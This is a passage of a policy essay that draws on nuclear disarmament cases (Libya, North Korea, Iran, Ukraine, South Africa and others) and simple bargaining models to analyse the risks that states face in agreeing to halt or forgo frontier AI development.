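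North Korea also rejected Libya's example while the deal still looked like a success. In January 2004 its foreign ministry called hopes that it would follow Libya a "folly of imbeciles", according to UPI (2004). When Bolton repeated the suggestion that July, the ministry called the American proposal a "sham offer". A North Korean spokesman quoted in the Washington Times (2004) said it was a daydream to expect the country to lay down its arms first while it was technically at war with the United States. North Korea offered a freeze in exchange for energy aid, an end to sanctions and removal from the terrorism list. At the time it objected to disarming first, which had left Libya with little to bargain with by March 2004.

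The stronger argument that Libya influenced North Korea is that its example ruled out a later disarmament deal. In *The Libyan-North Korean Connection*, Walsh (2004) thought that if the United States proved a reliable partner to Libya, North Korea might conclude that an agreement was possible. Bolton held Libya up as such an example, saying that the United States had "kept its word" and that even Pyongyang could see it. According to a South Korean newspaper, Seoul sent its foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, to ask Qaddafi to persuade Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, to disarm.

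The bombing made that advertisement worthless. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), published within days of the first strikes, argued that Pyongyang would see Libya as the third government in two decades, after the Soviet Union and Iraq, to make military concessions to the West and be destroyed. It also argued that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favoured a nuclear deal would now keep quiet. This could be true even though the regime had always distrusted Washington, because it concerns the few officials who might have argued for taking a risk.

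Later events give this some support. North Korea wrote its nuclear status into its constitution in 2012. In his *Concluding Speech at the March 2013 Plenary Meeting of the Central Committee* (2013), Kim said that building nuclear forces alongside the economy was a permanent strategy, not a temporary countermeasure. That speech did not mention Libya or Iraq, but in his main report to the same meeting he warned members to remember the countries in the Balkans and the Middle East that had given up their deterrents under pressure and become victims of aggression. He was speaking to his own party's officials, so the warning was not meant only for foreign audiences, although he also needed to justify the cost to them.

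But North Korea kept bargaining after 2011. In February 2012 it agreed to stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon in return for American food aid, but the deal collapsed when it launched a satellite that April. In 2019 Kim offered to give up Yongbyon. Open Nuclear Network's *North Korea's Nuclear Signalling* dates North Korea's renunciation of denuclearisation to 2022, eleven years after Gaddafi's fall. By then the Hanoi summit had failed and Kim was moving closer to Russia. The offers made after 2011 concerned tests and production, so they don't show that North Korea was still willing to give up finished weapons. It has not proposed a plan for handing those over since 2011, but it had made little progress on one before then either.

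Other things changed at about the same time. Kim Jong Il died in December 2011, and his son was young and had yet to secure his position. The arsenal was also growing. In the earlier inequality, Libya's fate would have raised *p*, the chance of betrayal, while each successful test raised *K*, the value of keeping the weapons. If the reward for disarming is still 30 but the arsenal is now worth 40 to its owner, the state will refuse even if it puts the chance of betrayal at zero, so no assurance could change its decision.

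If North Korea keeps its weapons because it fears betrayal, it should respond to a stronger assurance even if the reward stays the same. If it simply values the weapons more than anything on offer, only a bigger reward would move it, and probably not even that. The talks in Hanoi came closest to testing which reading is right. Kim asked for sanctions relief, which suggests that the reward mattered more. But his foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said afterwards that security mattered more to North Korea, and that it had asked about sanctions only because it thought the Americans would find military concessions too difficult. Nobody has yet offered North Korea a strong enough assurance to settle the question.

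Internal records would be better evidence than public statements. Minutes from the spring of 2011, or testimony from officials who were there, might show whether anyone had been arguing for disarmament and, if so, whether they lost because of Libya. Evidence of whether North Korea changed its production plans that year would also help. On the public evidence, Libya mainly gave North Korea a good justification for a policy it had already chosen. It may also have made full disarmament harder to propose in Pyongyang, but there is no sign that anyone was about to propose it.

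## How other governments read the cases, and whether precedents change decisions

The day before North Korea issued its statement on Libya in March 2011, Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, told a crowd in Mashhad much the same thing. In remarks quoted by the Stimson Center, he said Qaddafi had loaded his nuclear equipment onto a ship "on the heels of empty threats" and handed it to the West. He compared the rewards to giving a child "candy or chocolate". Iran, he said, had instead increased its nuclear efforts.

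Four years later Khamenei nonetheless let his government sign a nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers. Iran took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use, shipped nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted close inspection. In return, the six powers lifted many of their sanctions. Unlike Libya, Iran kept about 5,000 centrifuges running. Libya's example may therefore have affected the terms Khamenei would accept more than whether he would make a deal. But Iran had insisted on enriching uranium for years before 2011, so he might have held out for the same terms anyway.

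Trump abandoned the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. This was another example of the type shift problem, since a new president had dropped his predecessor's promise. Iran waited a year before exceeding the agreement's limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. It could do this because it had kept its plants, while Libya had nothing left to restart.

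When Iran and the United States began new talks in April 2025, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he would accept only a "Libyan-style" agreement, in which the Americans would go in, blow up the facilities and dismantle the equipment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, rejected the idea, and Iran continued to insist on enriching uranium.

### Attacked without a bomb

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of those talks, and on 22 June American bombers hit three of Iran's main nuclear sites. Israel said Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon. The IAEA had just found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors, but its director said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

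DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons, at about 440 kilograms. After the strikes, inspectors could not verify where much of it was. In July 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending inspectors' access until Iran's nuclear sites were safe from attack.

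The United States and Israel began a wider war on 28 February 2026. A strike that month killed Khamenei, who had declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

Iran was attacked when it had a nuclear programme but no bomb, and Iranians disagree about what lesson to draw. Many now think that Iran should have finished a bomb. *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, a Jerusalem Post summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, quotes the analyst Mohammad Ali Shabani as saying that under Khamenei the Iranians "paid for a bomb they didn't have". Khamenei had apparently hoped that uncertainty about Iran's intentions would deter an attack. Sina Toossi, an Iran specialist in Washington, says that those who favour restraint now struggle to explain what Iran gained by it.

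Others conclude that Iran's nuclear programme itself brought on the attacks and that rushing to build a bomb would bring more. Kourosh Ahmadi, a former Iranian diplomat, argued in the newspaper *Shargh* that Iran would be more likely to come under attack while it was building a weapon. Iran's enemies might well detect such an attempt, since they had found its nuclear sites and killed many of its scientists in 2025. Ahmadi also thought that careless talk about nuclear weapons was making it harder for officials to prevent another war.

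Both conclusions can be right, because the value of trying to build a bomb depends on the chance of finishing it as well as on the value of having one. Suppose Iran values a finished bomb at 100, would lose 60 if attacked, and has an even chance of finishing before an attack. Trying is then worth 50 − 30, or 20. Now suppose the war raises the value of a bomb to 150 but also shows that Iran has only a 25% chance of finishing in time. Trying is now worth 37.5 − 45, or −7.5, so Iran should not try, even though it wants a bomb more than before.

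That calculation assumes that Iran will be left alone if it holds back. If Iran thinks there is a 60% chance of another attack whatever it does, restraint is worth −36, and even a bad gamble on a bomb looks better. The United States would have to persuade Iran that restraint will keep it safe. This is the assurance dilemma, and two attacks in nine months have made such persuasion much harder.

### Iran's debate about the NPT

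On 28 March 2026, a month into the war, the Iranian member of parliament Malek Shariati introduced a bill to withdraw from the NPT, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the bill would also repeal the law implementing the 2015 agreement and support new nuclear agreements with friendly countries. Parliament had not met in person since the war began. Iran also submitted five working papers to that spring's NPT conference, which suggests that the government was not about to leave.

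The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, asked what Iran gained from a treaty in which "bullying parties" attack its nuclear facilities, but said Iran would abide by the treaty as long as it remained a member, according to FDD's *Iran Revives Threat to Withdraw From Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). Araghchi also complained, at a conference in Doha in December, that membership had not protected Iran's sites, and he acknowledged a debate about changing Iran's nuclear doctrine, according to eju.tv's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país “existe un debate”* (2026).

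The NPT never promised such protection. It recognises members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers' separate assurances to members do not cover an attack with conventional bombs. Iran had also given the IAEA grounds for complaint. Even so, a government deciding whether to stay in the treaty will ask whether membership makes it safer, and Iran's experience suggests that it does not.

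Pressure to leave the treaty grew in the autumn. On 9 September the IAEA's members voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Later that month another Iranian lawmaker submitted an urgent bill to withdraw. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security commission, replied that higher officials had ruled this out, according to Veto Gate, an Egyptian news site. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because merely announcing a withdrawal would harm the country.

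On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called it an "inevitable necessity" to examine withdrawal, review Iran's defence doctrine and establish deterrence. Tasnim News Agency's *Revising Iran’s Defense Doctrine Inevitable* (2026) also quotes the Assembly's warning, taken from the supreme leader, that concessions would not end American hostility and would only invite more demands and wars. This is the same problem as Schelling's gunman, who asks for one mile and then another. The Assembly could make the argument without Libya because Iran's own experience since 2015 was a better example for an Iranian audience.

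The National Security Council, not the Assembly, would make the decision, and the supreme leader would have the final say (Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026)). The council's head, Mohsen Rezaei, had said shortly before that it had made no decision. Later in November, Araghchi said that the official position was unchanged and that China and Russia, whose support Iran badly needs, opposed a shift (Gulf News' *China and Russia oppose change to Iran's nuclear doctrine* (2026)).

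Iran may also gain more by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty than by leaving it. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other governments would almost certainly take a withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb. The required three months' notice would give Israel and the United States time to strike, much as Russia would have had time to attack while Ukraine was taking control of its missiles. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, thinks Iran gets more from staying in the treaty while limiting inspections, because nobody can then be sure what it has.

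Some evidence suggests that the new leadership is less cautious about other weapons. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, notes that Ali Khamenei had capped the range of Iran's missiles at 2,000 kilometres. In March 2026 Iran fired two missiles at the base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, though it denied doing so. In October Mojtaba Khamenei's website published an order to answer threats with "no geographical limit". Isfahani concludes that Iran is racing towards a nuclear weapon, but the missile evidence shows only that the new leadership has dropped one of the old limits.

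### Ukraine's official position and public opinion

Ukraine's government has drawn a different lesson from its own case. On the memorandum's anniversary in 2025, the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called it "a piece of paper that has become synonymous with a failed security arrangement". He said Ukraine now trusted "the strength of our army and weapons", according to Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025). He asked for firm guarantees but not for nuclear weapons. A year later, the foreign ministry used the anniversary to call for more support and said it was awaiting a judgment against Russia in The Hague, UNN reports.

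Zelensky has come closer to raising the nuclear option. In October 2024 he said he had told Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or an alliance, and that he knew of no effective alliance except NATO. Within hours he said that Ukraine had chosen NATO and was not building a bomb. The next month *The Times* reported on a Ukrainian think-tank paper claiming the country could make a crude device within months from plutonium in its spent reactor fuel. The foreign ministry replied that Ukraine remained committed to the NPT and had no plans to build nuclear weapons.

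The Ukrainian public is keener than its government to restore the country's nuclear weapons. In December 2024 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 73% of Ukrainians supported doing so. The government has good reasons to disagree. Trying to build a bomb would put at risk the Western arms and money Ukraine depends on, and Russia, which is already at war with Ukraine, would have strong reason to attack the programme. By the logic of the Iranian example, Ukraine may be right not to try to build a bomb even if it wishes it had one.

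### South Korea, Japan and Poland

The Budapest Memorandum is an imperfect comparison for South Korea, Japan and Poland, because they have defense treaties with the United States. They worry that the United States might not honor those treaties.

South Koreans' support for having their own nuclear weapons is probably explained more by North Korea's weapons than by Ukraine's fate, though people often connect it with Ukraine. The Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul, found that 55.6% of the public supported the idea in 2010, before the bombing of Libya, and 66.5% in February 2013, just after North Korea's third nuclear test and a year before Russia took Crimea. Support was 70.2% in 2022 and 76.2% in 2025, the highest figure Asan had recorded, but it has risen more slowly since the invasion of Crimea than it did between 2010 and 2013.

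Support also weakens when people consider the costs. In 2023 the Korea Institute for National Unification asked about a thousand people a similar question, and about 60% were in favour. Support dropped below 40% when the institute mentioned particular costs, such as economic sanctions or the end of the American alliance. South Korea's foreign policy specialists, whose work involves weighing those costs, are less keen. In a survey published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2024, 34% of them supported nuclear weapons and 53% did not.

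South Korean policy has responded to American promises. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said his country might have to build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew. In April he and Biden signed the Washington Declaration, in which the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Yoon may have raised the idea partly to get that result, using doubt about an assurance as a bargaining tool, as Kravchuk had used Ukraine's warheads.

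Japan has more reason than any other country to dislike nuclear weapons, and its three non-nuclear principles rule out possessing them, making them or allowing them into the country. Three days after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the former prime minister Shinzo Abe said that Japan should discuss hosting American nuclear weapons. In a poll by the *Sankei* newspaper and FNN television that March, 83% agreed that Japan should discuss this, but only about 20% wanted it to work towards hosting the weapons. Reuters reported in August 2025 that 41% in a recent survey supported revising the principles, compared with 20% in a newspaper poll three years earlier. Different pollsters conducted the two surveys, so the real change may be smaller. When an official in the prime minister's office told reporters in December 2025 that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons, the government quickly reaffirmed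 the principles.

In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, reminded parliament that Russia had invaded Ukraine after Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal, and said that Poland should explore its options, including nuclear ones. The president at the time, Andrzej Duda, asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. In Polish polls that year, around half of respondents supported a national nuclear arsenal. In February 2026 Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, said that he supported Poland joining a nuclear project, and the next month Tusk confirmed that Poland was talking to France about a role in French deterrence.

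So far the Polish government has sought a share in other countries' nuclear weapons and has not started developing its own. That fits a fear of losing American protection better than a belief that every state needs a bomb. Trump had suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine a few days before Tusk spoke, which may have influenced the Poles at least as much as the 1994 Budapest Memorandum did.

### Evidence on assurances and alliances

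If a broken promise makes other states want nuclear weapons, a believable one should make them want the weapons less. Political scientists have tested this by recording, for each country and year, whether a nuclear power had promised to defend the country and whether it was exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons. Using such data, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states with a guarantee were less likely to take each of those steps.

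Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) compares different kinds of security commitment. He found the clearest effect on proliferation where a protector had stationed nuclear weapons on its ally's territory, and less consistent evidence for treaties alone. Stationing troops abroad also seems to have more effect than promises.

These results are hard to interpret. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change the answer. Two of the ten, Britain and France, built theirs while allied to the United States. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested many factors proposed in earlier studies and found that few reliably predicted which states would seek the bomb. Protectors also choose whom to protect, which biases the statistics. Guarantees will look less effective than they are if they go to the allies most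 tempted to build a bomb, and more effective if they go to friends who never wanted one.

When security guarantees work, it may be because the protected state fears losing them rather than because it feels reassured. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons in the 1960s by threatening to withdraw its protection. The Budapest Memorandum gave the United States no such leverage over Ukraine, because it promised Ukraine little that the United States could threaten to take away.

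Reassurance can also increase public support for acquiring nuclear weapons. In Sukin's survey experiment in South Korea, a more credible American nuclear commitment made people more supportive of a South Korean bomb. She suggests they feared that the United States might be too ready to use nuclear weapons on their behalf, and wanted their own country to make that decision.

All of this concerns alliances and guarantees, which are stronger than what Ukraine received. Jeffrey Knopf's edited volume *Security Assurances and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012) is closer to the question because it compares countries that received various kinds of promises. Its case studies suggest that assurances can help, but mostly in combination with other measures and where a government already has its own reasons to forgo nuclear weapons. Ukraine was such a case in 1994, as its leaders had little interest in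 deterrence and wanted good relations with the West. The book predates Russia's seizure of Crimea, so it covers whether assurances helped bring about disarmament but not what happened after the most famous one failed.

The invasion of 2022 changed public opinion in Europe. In Germany, a poll for the television programme *Panorama* that June found 52% in favour of keeping American nuclear weapons in the country, the first majority it had recorded. *Hawks in the Making?* (2023), by Michal Onderco, Michal Smetana and Tom Etienne, compared surveys from 2020 and 2022 in Germany and the Netherlands and found that both publics had become more favourable to nuclear deterrence. Everyone surveyed in 2022 had lived through the same invasion, so comparing the two years cannot separate the effect of Ukraine's disarmament from the effect of a large war nearby. People may have wanted American weapons only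 because they feared Russia, without thinking about the Budapest Memorandum.

Governments' actions are a better test than opinion polls. No new state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea in 2006, and none has left the NPT since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The bombing of Libya and the seizure of Crimea did not set off a rush to acquire nuclear weapons. But no state has handed over a finished arsenal since the 1990s. If the two cases mainly discourage states from disarming, the effect would appear only in states that have something to give up, and there have hardly been enough of those to tell.

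### States that disarmed and were left alone

Ukraine and Libya are the best-known cases of disarmament. Several other states also gave up nuclear weapons or serious attempts to build them, and no foreign power invaded those states or overthrew their governments.

| State | What it gave up | Protection or promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, dismantled by 1991 | None specific to the decision | Negotiated end of white rule in 1994 |
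| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 inherited strategic warheads | Same text as Ukraine | No attack |
| Belarus | 81 inherited missiles | Same text as Ukraine | No attack; heavy dependence on Russia |
| Argentina and Brazil | Research that could have led to a bomb | Inspections of each other from 1991 | No attack |
| Taiwan | A secret programme, closed in 1988 | American arms, but no defence treaty since 1980 | No invasion; growing Chinese pressure |
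| South Korea | A secret programme, abandoned in the 1970s | American treaty and troops | No second Korean War |

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled after he became president in 1989. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the danger that had justified the bombs was fading. Many people suspect that he also did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. His government gave up power through negotiations, and he then served for two years as a deputy president under Nelson Mandela.

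Argentina and Brazil were rivals but had never come close to war in the nuclear age. They returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, opened their nuclear sites to each other, and set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect them. Each could watch the other disarm, so neither had to rely on a promise from a stronger power.

The United States forced South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programs. In 1975 and 1976 it pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and indicated that the alliance was at stake. In Taiwan it acted on information from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who was working for the CIA. South Korea kept its defense treaty with the United States and its American garrison. Taiwan had already lost its own treaty, and it is too early to say how its decision will turn out, because China has grown far stronger since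 1988.

Kazakhstan and Belarus offer the closest comparison with Ukraine because their memoranda were almost identical to its own, yet Russia attacked only Ukraine. Russia's aims for each country can explain the difference, which the wording cannot. Kazakhstan never tried to join NATO and belongs to Russia's own military alliance. When riots broke out there in January 2022, its president invited in troops from that alliance, most of them Russian, and they left within two weeks. Belarus formed a union with Russia in 1999, let Russia attack Ukraine from its territory in 2022, and has hosted Russian nuclear weapons since 2023.

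Neither country's case shows that the memoranda worked, since Russia had little to gain by invading a country that already gave it most of what it wanted. Kazakhstan may also have faced pressure for disagreeing with Russia. In June 2022 its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin in public that he would not recognise the Russian-backed republics in the Donbas. A few weeks later a Russian court ordered the pipeline that carries most of Kazakhstan's oil exports to close for a month, officially over paperwork about oil spills. A higher court soon replaced the closure with a small fine.

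### Why the famous failures mislead

Of the nine states discussed here, including Ukraine and Libya, two later came under a major attack from outside. That is 22%, close to the highest risk that the disarming state in the first worked example could accept. This figure is not a reliable estimate of the next state's risk, because states choose whether to disarm, and those that feel safest are the most willing. Argentina would probably have been safe with or without a promise, so its safety is not evidence of whether a promise would protect a country with a powerful enemy next door.

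A state deciding whether to disarm should look at the states whose situation was most like its own. Suppose that eight out of ten disarming states live in quiet regions and face a 2% risk of attack, while the other two face a 60% risk. The average is just under 14%. A state in danger that relied on this average would disarm when it should not. A state in a quiet region would keep a weapon it did not need if it thought only of the two famous victims.

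The second mistake is more likely because people remember failures better than successes. Ukrainian officials mark the anniversary of the Budapest Memorandum every December, and journalists often mention it when a government talks about nuclear weapons, but nobody commemorates the absence of a war between Brazil and Argentina. Leaders who want a bomb also have a reason to cite the failures, as North Korea's do.

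Even after correcting for memory, disarmament does not look safe for a state in real danger. Of the nine states, only Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea disarmed while a hostile neighbour claimed some or all of their territory. Russia invaded Ukraine, which had only assurances. Taiwan has American weapons and is separated from China by sea, but its outcome is still undecided. South Korea has had a defence treaty and tens of thousands of American troops throughout, and North Korea has not invaded it again.

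## What a state gives up by forgoing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the computing power and skill needed to build them. Proposals to limit it are of two kinds. In a mutual halt, every party stops, and each mainly needs assurance that the others have stopped too. In an unequal bargain, some states stop while others continue, and those that stop depend on the goodwill of states that are growing stronger, as Ukraine and Libya did.

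### Stopping together and stopping alone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted a treaty for a mutual halt, meant to prevent superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until someone knows how to build it safely. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training some models available in 2025 had already taken several times that many. Members would also ban research that makes AI more capable, and would let inspectors monitor any cluster of chips worth more than about $500,000 at 2025 prices. They could keep using the AI they already had. The halt might last for decades.

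Each government in such a deal fears that the other will cheat. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats this as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop than race but will race if it expects the other to. In *Part III* of a series on chips that can prove how they are used, Aarne and Petrie (2025) estimate when a halt would hold. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much to a government as keeping today's balance of power, and whoever cheats first wins 75% of the time. If losing is worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. But the race might also end in a great-power war or in humans losing control of AI. If those outcomes are also worth nothing, an 11% chance that either happens would cancel the gain from cheating. Aarne and Petrie's own calculation gives roughly 10%.

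The result depends on both governments believing in the danger. It also depends on the head start a state gains by cheating, which shrinks if the other side notices quickly and resumes its own work. Ukraine had no such option once its last warheads had left for Russia.

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China some powers that other members lack. They would at first be the only members of the governing council, each with a veto, and their inspectors would have to approve in person any training run above 10²² operations in any member state. States that refused to join would get no AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, they would face sanctions, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members would have a right to carry out limited cyber and military operations against the facilities. A government that joined under that threat would need to believe that complying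 would keep it safe, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject a voluntary moratorium and expect the great powers to keep developing AI. Each would be deterred from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or by bombing data centres. The strategy's nonproliferation measures would deny advanced chips to other actors they consider dangerous, such as terrorists and pariah states.

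This strategy restrains states unequally and promises pariah states nothing in return. They can't be betrayed, but they also have no reason to cooperate. The great powers do need an assurance, because a government will hold back from a bid for dominance only if it thinks its data centres will then be left alone.

### Frontier AI beside warheads and centrifuges

| Property | Ukraine's warheads | Libya's centrifuges | Frontier AI |
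|---|---|---|---|
| Existing or prospective | Existing, but without operational control | Prospective | Current models exist; superintelligence does not |
| Military value | High if Ukraine had gained control | Probably none by 2011 | High for hacking; uncertain beyond that |
| Civilian value | Reactor fuel | Very little | Very large |
| Speed of obsolescence | Five to ten years | Slow | Months |
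| Ease of hiding | Hard | Possible for years | Hard for large data centres; easy for models and ideas |
| Time to rebuild | At least five years for enrichment | Many years, if ever | Short if the chips remain; perhaps a decade if they don't |

A state that joined MIRI's proposed halt would, like Libya, mostly be giving up something it had not yet built. Libyan officials disagreed about how close they had been to a bomb. Governments will disagree even more about the value of superintelligence, because nobody has built it.

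The military value of current AI is easier to judge, at least for hacking. According to the American magazine Persuasion (2026), the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it was so good at cyberattacks. The magazine quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He was presumably describing an authorised test, which may have been easier than a real attack.

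Frontier AI can help a state break into an enemy's networks, but this ability doesn't deter attacks as a warhead does. A warhead deters because the enemy knows what it will do, and a state that reveals how it can break into a network gives the enemy a chance to fix the flaw. The same AI can also find flaws in a state's own networks before someone else does, so even a state that never wanted to attack anyone would be more exposed without it to every state that had it.

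AI differs most from the nuclear cases in its civilian value. Giving up its warheads did not make Ukraine poorer, and it got fuel for its power stations in exchange. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but they accept that their agreement would mean forgoing real benefits and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. These losses add to *K*, the value of keeping the asset in the earlier inequality, even for a state with no enemies. In an unequal bargain they eventually become military losses too, since a richer rival can afford more weapons.

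AI also goes out of date much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, if one state stopped its research for three years while its rival continued and kept its methods secret, the first state would need 27 times as much computing as its rival to train an equally capable model. It could therefore fall far behind even if it kept all its chips.

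Inspectors can find large data centres, because these need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But a trained model is a computer file, so a government could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy, which it could not do with a warhead. Research is even harder to check. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would notice a large secret programme, but that an unconventional approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

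How quickly a state could restart depends mainly on what happens to the chips. MIRI's draft leaves them in place under monitoring, and acknowledges that a state might therefore break out quickly. If everyone dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take ten years or more. Leaving the chips in place has one advantage for a nervous government, because every party could still respond if another cheated. Iran kept some centrifuges running under the 2015 nuclear deal, so it could step up enrichment after Trump abandoned the deal.

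### The leading state

A leading state that forgoes frontier AI gives up its lead. The American lead in late 2025 was not large. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought another country would catch up within a couple of years.

American leaders may value the lead much more than those figures suggest. In July 2026 Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period" (reported in Greminger 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). A president who believes this will want a very large reward for stopping.

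He will also worry about being overtaken by a country that never joined. MIRI argues that a halt can work without every country if its members control the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is more plausible for large training runs than for research, for the reasons above. But the leader risks much less than Ukraine did. If the halt failed, the United States would still have its nuclear weapons, its allies and most of its chips, and it could resume AI development.

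### The closest follower

A mutual halt would appeal to a state just behind the leader, such as China, because the gap would stop growing. In an unequal bargain, that state would have to let the gap grow and rely on American promises. Patell and Guest consider this situation from the American side, asking how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". If it can't, a rival may attack before the United States is ready.

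Both of the problems that undid the Budapest Memorandum are worse for an agreement to forgo frontier AI. The power shift problem is worse because the state making the promise might become so strong that ordinary penalties stop mattering. Patell and Guest point out that a financial penalty that seems large today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. A bad reputation hurts a government only while it needs other governments, and the United States might stop needing them. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

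Paying a large sum in advance would do little to prove a government's good faith. An aggressive government expects to gain more later than a peaceful one does, so it has even more reason to avoid an early war and would pay too.

Ukraine's disarmament did little to cause Russia's economic growth. But in an unequal AI bargain, the state making the promise would grow stronger by developing the frontier AI that the other state had agreed to forgo. The other state's restraint would therefore help create the imbalance that made the promise unsafe.

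The type shift problem is worse because no official has ever held this kind of power. A president's record of restraint comes from a time when other states could push back. Patell and Guest think rivals may assume that American aims would become more aggressive as dominance came within reach.

Their model gives a rule for when a rival would attack. Let *c* be the rival's loss from a preventive war, *V* its loss if it is trampled, and *p* the chance that a peaceful American government turns aggressive. The rival attacks if *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. If it would lose 60 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will tolerate a risk of up to 60%. War between nuclear powers would be ruinous, so a rival might tolerate quite a high risk.

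The risk might also be much lower than talk of dominance suggests. Patell and Guest stress that a rival would be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, since the United States would still have to escape unacceptable nuclear retaliation. The rival would also be unsure whether the United States would gain such an advantage, and whether it would then use it. If the rival put these three chances at 50%, 60% and 40%, the overall risk would be 12%, far too low to justify a war.

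But a promise good enough to prevent a war may not be good enough to make a state stop its own AI programme. A follower that distrusts the promise can keep building, which is far less damaging to it than fighting. Suppose that continuing to build would cut its risk of being trampled from 12% to 4%. A reward for stopping would then have to make up for the extra eight percentage points of risk as well as the lost economic benefits. If being trampled counts as a loss of 100, the extra risk is an expected loss of 8. If it means the end of the state and counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 80.

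Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that a state leading in AI might make to other states. It could promise to respect their sovereignty, for example by not building missile defences that would make their nuclear weapons useless. Or it could promise to preserve the balance of power, by capping its own AI or sharing it. The leader would much prefer to promise to respect sovereignty, since it could then keep most of the benefits of its lead.

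A lagging state that accepts the promise of sovereignty can name only the dangerous technologies it foresees. Aarne and Petrie warn that by the time others appear, the state will be at a "massive overall technological and economic disadvantage" and will find it hard to renegotiate. They think lagging states may therefore press early for a balance of power, while they still have military and economic leverage. Ukraine likewise lost its leverage as it gave up its warheads.

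### Middle powers and the "Vassal's Wager"

Countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could probably never have led in frontier AI, so they give up much less than China would by forgoing a frontier programme. But they can lose leverage. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, but the superpowers want to replace both with domestic suppliers. Like Ukraine's ageing warheads, this leverage is useful mainly for bargaining and will lose value over time.

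A middle power can try to use that leverage to gain a patron. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which summarises a study of possible AI races, calls this the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins. The study assumes that once AI can do most AI research, the leader's advantage will keep growing until nobody can resist it. The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids a devastating war with its rival. The middle power has little influence over any of these outcomes.

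If the chances are 50%, 80% and 80%, the patron succeeds only 32% of the time. Even then, the middle power would have "absolutely no recourse" if the patron violated its sovereignty. If the patron then had a 75% chance of behaving well, the middle power would win its wager 24% of the time.

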